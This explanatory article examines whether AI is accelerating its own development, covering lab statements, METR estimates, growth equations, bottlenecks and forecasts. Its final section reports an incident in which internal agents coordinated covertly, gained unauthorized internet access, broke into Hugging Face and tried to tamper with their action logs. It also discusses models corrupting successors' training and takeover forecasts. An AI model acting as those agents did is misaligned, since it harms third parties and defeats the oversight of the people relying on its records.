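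In late November, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu gave recursive self-improvement much more credit, telling the Financial Times that it was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes the approach as AI systems helping scientists design, train, debug and improve successor systems. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that Kavukcuoglu also credited it with Google's more frequent model releases. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since October.

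Part of the conflict comes from how the term is defined. A company where AI helps engineers with code and experiments meets the definition in these articles, but it could also report that some components were becoming automated while people remained involved. Kavukcuoglu did not claim more autonomy than that. On Google DeepMind's podcast ten days earlier, he said that agents control part of the computing power for developing future Gemini models and use it to run experiments. He also said the laboratory was still far from a complete cycle in which a system develops successive generations without people.

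The claim about speed is harder to reconcile. If AI was a major reason Google's models improved and came out faster, then development as a whole did speed up, and the disagreement is about whether the effect was significant. The situation may have changed between October and the end of November, though six or seven weeks is a short time for that. The number of releases doesn't settle the question either, because a company can release several models from much the same work.

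The two statements also had different purposes. In a safety report, the company has to assess whether automated research has become a danger, and a finding of no significant acceleration supports the case that the model is safe to release. In an interview about the company's progress, its head has a reason to emphasize how well the new methods work. Google hasn't disclosed how much computing power the agents control or how much of the recent improvement came from automated research. Without those figures, the most cautious reading is that AI now does useful parts of the work at Google DeepMind and that its effect on the overall pace is unknown.

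Google and Anthropic may also have had different experiences, since they organize their research differently and may use their agents for different things. But the two companies' findings don't establish this, because METR measured the rise in Anthropic's benchmark scores against a fixed earlier period, while Google made its own assessment by its own standard. Anthropic had also judged in April that the acceleration was well short of a doubling, six months before METR estimated it at about twofold.

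OpenAI's best-known statement is that GPT-5.3-Codex was "instrumental in creating itself", which is a narrower claim than Kavukcuoglu's. The debugging it refers to is similar to Claude's search for the faulty setting at Anthropic. In both cases, the model helped engineers fix a process they had designed and started.

### People are still in the loop

None of the three companies has shown a model training its successor without people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, but researchers at Anthropic reported "signs of life", meaning early indications that such contributions could come soon.

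A demonstration of a complete cycle of self-improvement would have to start with a model, a fixed amount of computing power and a general goal. The model would choose the methods, prepare the data, run the training and handle its failures. Outside testers would then need to find the new model better than the old one across a wide range of tasks, including building models. If an engineer had restarted the run after a crash, or a manager had chosen between two designs, the result would show a high degree of automation but not a complete cycle.

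AI can speed up development long before that point. An engineer who once wrote programs may now oversee several agents and decide what they should try next. Anthropic expects review to become a new bottleneck, because people may not be able to review code as fast as Claude writes it. The company could hire more reviewers or give more of the reviewing to AI, as it has begun to do with its automated reviewer.

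## What a runaway process would require

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but that doesn't show whether the pace will keep rising. In a runaway process, each gain would make the next one come sooner, without more people or chips. Economists have worked out under what conditions this could happen, but nobody has good measurements of the quantities that determine whether it would.

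### Three ways to go faster

Let A stand for the level of a company's software, meaning how much ability its methods get out of a fixed number of chips. The table starts at 1 and compares four imaginary companies:

| After | Old pace | One-time gain | Steady faster growth | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 years | 4 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 years | 8 | 16 | 64 | 64 |
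| 4 years | 16 | 32 | 256 | 1,024 |

The first company doubles its software level every year. The second does too, but it also finds a trick that doubles the level one extra time, which puts it a year ahead of the first without changing its pace. The third doubles its level twice a year. The fourth doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, three times in the third and four times in the fourth.

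After three years, the last two companies have reached the same level, so comparing one early period with one later period can't always distinguish them. METR's main estimate is a comparison of this kind, and it is equally consistent with a lasting shift to a faster pace and the start of an acceleration. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds.

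*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that AI alone can keep accelerating, with no growth in human labor or training compute. The paper distinguishes this from full automation, which Good treated as enough for an intelligence explosion. A company could automate all its research and still see progress slow if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than its AI's ability to find them.

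### The standard model

The usual way to study this race is an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for economic growth. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applied it to software. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, write it as

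dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The left side is how fast the software level rises, and E is research effort. The return to effort, λ, is 1 if doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress, and lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The other exponent, β, measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as the company can hire. If AI does all of it, better software also means more or better researchers, so the model sets E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this and dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate:

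(1/A) dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ.

As A rises, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. Many papers use the ratio r = λ/β, which puts the threshold at r = 1.

Each time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β). With β = 1 and a first doubling that takes six months, the doublings take this many months:

| λ | Length compared with the last doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
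|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 23 |
| 1.0 | the same | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 6.0 | 7.4 | 9.1 | 11.2 | 13.8 | 47 |

Every row assumes that AI does all the research. In the top row, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 46 months. Real software can't become infinitely good, so r must drop below 1 at some point. The equation doesn't predict how far progress would get before r drops.

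A process that fades can still begin with a large jump. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one benchmark, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that take a researcher up to a working day. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, though this figure could be about ten times too high or too low. It also assumes that future expert-level models will need no more computing power to run than today's. Even if r were below 1, a company that went from thousands of researchers to millions might make several years of progress before it slowed down.

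### Estimates of the returns

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r from the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1 for explosive progress. But the 90 percent intervals are very wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), and two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

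Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. The equation reaches infinity only about two months later, so the tenfold figure comes from a point where the model is close to breaking down. At the bottom of the first interval, each doubling would instead take about a fifth longer than the one before.

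The historical data have other problems. Computing power grew very quickly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from chips, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave out later stages of training and better scaffolds, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers, and the result depends on which neighboring fields the count includes. Economists have tested the equation mainly on growth of a few percent a year.

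The step E = kA is questionable too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the standard models measure research in a single unit of efficiency. Halving the cost of running a model provides twice as many researchers of the same quality, while a more capable model provides better ones. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that mediocre researchers, however many, may not be able to replace one genius. If so, gains in capability could matter more than the equation implies, and cheaper copies could matter less.

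### Was the loop strong enough by mid-2026?

Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough calculation for the present, while people still do much of the research. They multiply three numbers:

1. How much the methods improve when research effort rises by 1 percent. Both algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs have roughly tripled each year, so they use 1 percent.
2. How much research effort rises when a model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Nobody has measured this, so call it x.
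3. How many points the index rises as methods improve. They estimate 6.5 points each time efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7.

The loop sustains itself if 1 × x × 6.5 is greater than 1, where x is the proportional gain in research productivity from each extra point. This requires x to be above roughly 0.15, or a gain of about 15 percent per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on programmers' productivity. Anthropic's researchers later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that gain is 9 percent a point, well below 15 percent. Even 9 percent is probably too high. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI was worth as much as having every employee work four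 times as fast. Todd cites Greenblatt's own estimate as about 1.6 times, or 3 percent a point.

These are averages over more than a year, and the effect per point is probably rising. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Productivity would have had to rise about tenfold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold. Anthropic's staff guessed in October that it had risen twelvefold, but in informal polls and with a more capable model. The calculation is decent evidence that the loop was too weak to sustain itself up to mid-2026, but it can't rule out that this has changed since.

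### The case that the loop is closing

Anthropic described three possible futures in June. In the first, progress stalls because scaling stops working or chips and electricity run short. The company considers this unlikely, since none of the capabilities it measures has leveled off. In the second, AI does most of the development while people set directions and judge results, and each gain in efficiency adds to the last. Anthropic thinks AI development is heading toward this future. In the third, AI builds its own successors, and the supply of computing power largely determines the pace.

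The best new evidence for this view is how quickly AI is taking over whole tasks. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. The other 74 percent probably contains the harder work, so the next 25 points may take longer.

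Lorica reported that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Many forecasters now expect full automation of AI research within a few years, or something close to it:

| Forecaster | When | Forecast |
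|---|---|---|
| AI experts in a METR study | August 2025 | 20 percent chance that effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 |
| Superforecasters in the same study | August 2025 | 8 percent chance of the same |
| Todd | Spring 2026 | An intelligence explosion in 3–4 years on current trends, or 1–2 years if progress accelerates |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder | May 2026 | 60 percent chance by the end of 2028 of an AI that could build its successor alone |
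| Chan and colleagues | September 2026 | AI completes research projects lasting months by mid-2028, if trends hold |
| Todd | November 2026 | Near-full automation of Anthropic's research plausible by the end of 2027 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | November 2026 | AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of months |

The forecasts are hard to compare because they concern different events. An AI might be able to build its successor well before a company lets it, and neither event guarantees acceleration. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) found signs that participants had understood the threefold speed-up differently, even though they had a written definition.

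Several people brought their predicted dates forward after METR's November report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a prediction by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Cautious forecasts have sometimes been too low. Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Still, most dates in the table come from extrapolating trends that so far cover mainly tasks with clear goals.

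### Compute for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, so if a company has a thousand times as many researchers and no more chips, each gets a thousandth of the computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive two conditions for an intelligence explosion. Thinking must be able to replace much of the experimenting, and AI must improve faster than ideas become harder to find. If thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, the supply of chips limits research output however many researchers are added.

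In Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate, labor could replace compute well enough for an explosion. But Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software-driven explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings on whether labor can replace compute inconclusive.

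More efficient methods don't solve this problem by themselves. Suppose a useful experiment takes a hundredth of the compute of the largest training run. A new method might double what that compute achieves, but the company will use the same method in the large run, so its budget still covers the same number of useful experiments.

The main reply is that researchers can learn from much smaller experiments. They already predict the performance of large models from tiny ones, and AI may get better at this. AI can also earn money to buy more chips, although building factories and power plants takes years.

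Some methods also work well only with more chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is a model's capability and T is its training compute. Better methods help only until A reaches T. After that, a brilliant new method achieves nothing until the company gets more chips. Real methods are less extreme, but they do lean this way. One study they cite found that efficiency improved about 1.5-fold a year in small training runs and 2.5-fold in frontier ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that a handful of methods that work better at large scale may explain much of the measured progress. Perhaps researchers found such methods because their supply of chips kept growing, in which case AI researchers with a fixed supply might find different ones.

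Training also takes time. A frontier run can last three months or more, so a company that trains each generation from scratch could finish only about four a year, even if every other step were instant. It could go faster by repeatedly training the same model further, but nobody knows how much the model would improve.

### When people are the slowest part

Human code review has already become a second limit at Anthropic. Computer scientists know the general rule as Amdahl's law: if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole goes

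1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. If people keep 5 percent of the work and AI does the rest instantly, the limit is 20 times. Anthropic argues that AI would bring compounding acceleration even if it never developed good research judgment, because people would spend their time on the few percent of work that consists of choosing directions. But with a fixed human share, the result is one large speed-up. For the acceleration to continue, that share has to keep shrinking.

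Thomas Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's eightfold rise in code gives a more realistic version. Kwa allows researchers to shift their time to whatever holds them back. If they used to spend half their time coding, and code is a poor replacement for thinking and reading, their research output rises by

U = (0.5/√s + 0.5)^(−2),

where s is how much faster they write code. At s = 23.3, the value that fits the eightfold rise, research output is 2.75 times the old level. At s = 100 it is 3.3 times, and with instant coding it would be exactly 4. Going from 23 times to infinitely fast would add less than the first 23-fold speed-up did.

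The eightfold rise in code output that Anthropic reports is evidence against the strictest kind of bottleneck. If every hour's worth of code required an hour of other work, output could at most have doubled. Researchers evidently found uses for more code, unless most of the extra lines have little value.

A company can loosen these limits by automating the remaining human work. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that an explosion could happen despite such bottlenecks if automation of both software and hardware research advances fast enough. Research judgment is probably the hardest part to automate. Mythos Preview usually did better than researchers in Anthropic's test of choosing next steps, but that test used only moments when the researchers had gone wrong. In 127 other moments, when the researchers' next move had been strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only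 about 20 percent of the time. Anthropic suggests that models may still acquire this judgment, as they eventually did the ability to explain jokes.

Uneven abilities could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. If training consists of two equally expensive steps and AI makes one nearly free, the total cost falls by almost half. Progress looks explosive during that drop, then stalls because the other step accounts for nearly all the remaining cost. A later advance on that step could start another spurt, so neither a surge nor a plateau reliably predicts what comes next.

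### Copies of the same model

Salvaggio doubts that copies of one model supply enough variety, and compares a closed system of such agents to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker. In this comparison, the agents choose similar tasks, reinforce one another's habits and suppress anything new.

Anthropic's nine research agents converged on similar ideas until people gave each one a different starting direction. Salvaggio's comparison fits some loops much better than others. A model that only rereads its own answers gets no new information, whereas an agent that runs an experiment can get a result that neither it nor its copies predicted. Companies can also add new data, different models and user feedback to a loop.

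Salvaggio accepts that training on checkable answers has made models much better at code and mathematics, but argues that this need not improve the other abilities research depends on. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration, in tasks such as optimizing algorithms, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. In that case, AI might train models ever more efficiently while remaining mediocre at messier work. A counterargument is that a narrow system might discover something with broad effects, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

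### Evidence and extrapolation

The forecast of a runaway depends on several premises, and the support for them varies a great deal:

| Premise | Evidence | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| AI already speeds up AI research | METR's assessment and company data | The exact size of the effect |
| AI will do nearly all the research | AI completes more work with little supervision | That this continues through the hardest tasks |
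| Returns to effort outweigh harder ideas | Historical estimates of r, mostly above 1 | That r stays above 1 with AI researchers and fixed compute |
| Nothing else caps progress | METR saw no obvious obstacle for the next year | Everything after that |
| Acceleration lasts until AI far exceeds people | None directly | The whole premise |

The companies hold most of the better data on the middle rows. To estimate how strongly better models increase research effort, Cunningham and colleagues would need to know how much the laboratories spend on running AI researchers, but they found no public figures.

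### Losing control before full automation

People could lose control of AI development even if none of the later premises hold. They stay in control only if they notice problems in time to fix them, and they could lose that ability while still choosing every research direction. If engineers read code no faster than in 2024 and their company produces eight times as much, they can read only an eighth of it. Human review slows progress but is also a safeguard, and competition gives companies a reason to remove it.

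According to Chan and colleagues, the problem could grow as people do less of the research, because they lose practice and have fewer opportunities to spot mistakes. Models with harmful goals could also corrupt the training of their successors. Anthropic warns that even without any intent, the rare misbehavior of today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build the next ones. Nobody has shown this happening in the development of a frontier model.

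Agents have already escaped their limits without a runaway process. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident involving about 1,200 of its internal agents, which were supposed to complete security tests in isolation. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to tamper with records of their actions. They were taking tests rather than building a successor, but a company that hands its research to large teams of agents would depend on the same kinds of barriers.

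In May, METR criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July covers this case because its threshold depends on the pace of progress. A company can therefore cross the threshold while people are still doing much of the work.

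At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and days later it declared that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected. Counting expected progress makes sense because METR's estimate relied on about a year of data, and if progress were accelerating, a company that waited for another year of data could find its models several generations more advanced. But outsiders can't check a forecast whose inputs are secret.

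The threshold measures speed, which is only one part of the danger. METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low even though they may already have crossed the threshold. A company could also lose oversight while staying below a doubling if it let agents change its training systems without checking their work.
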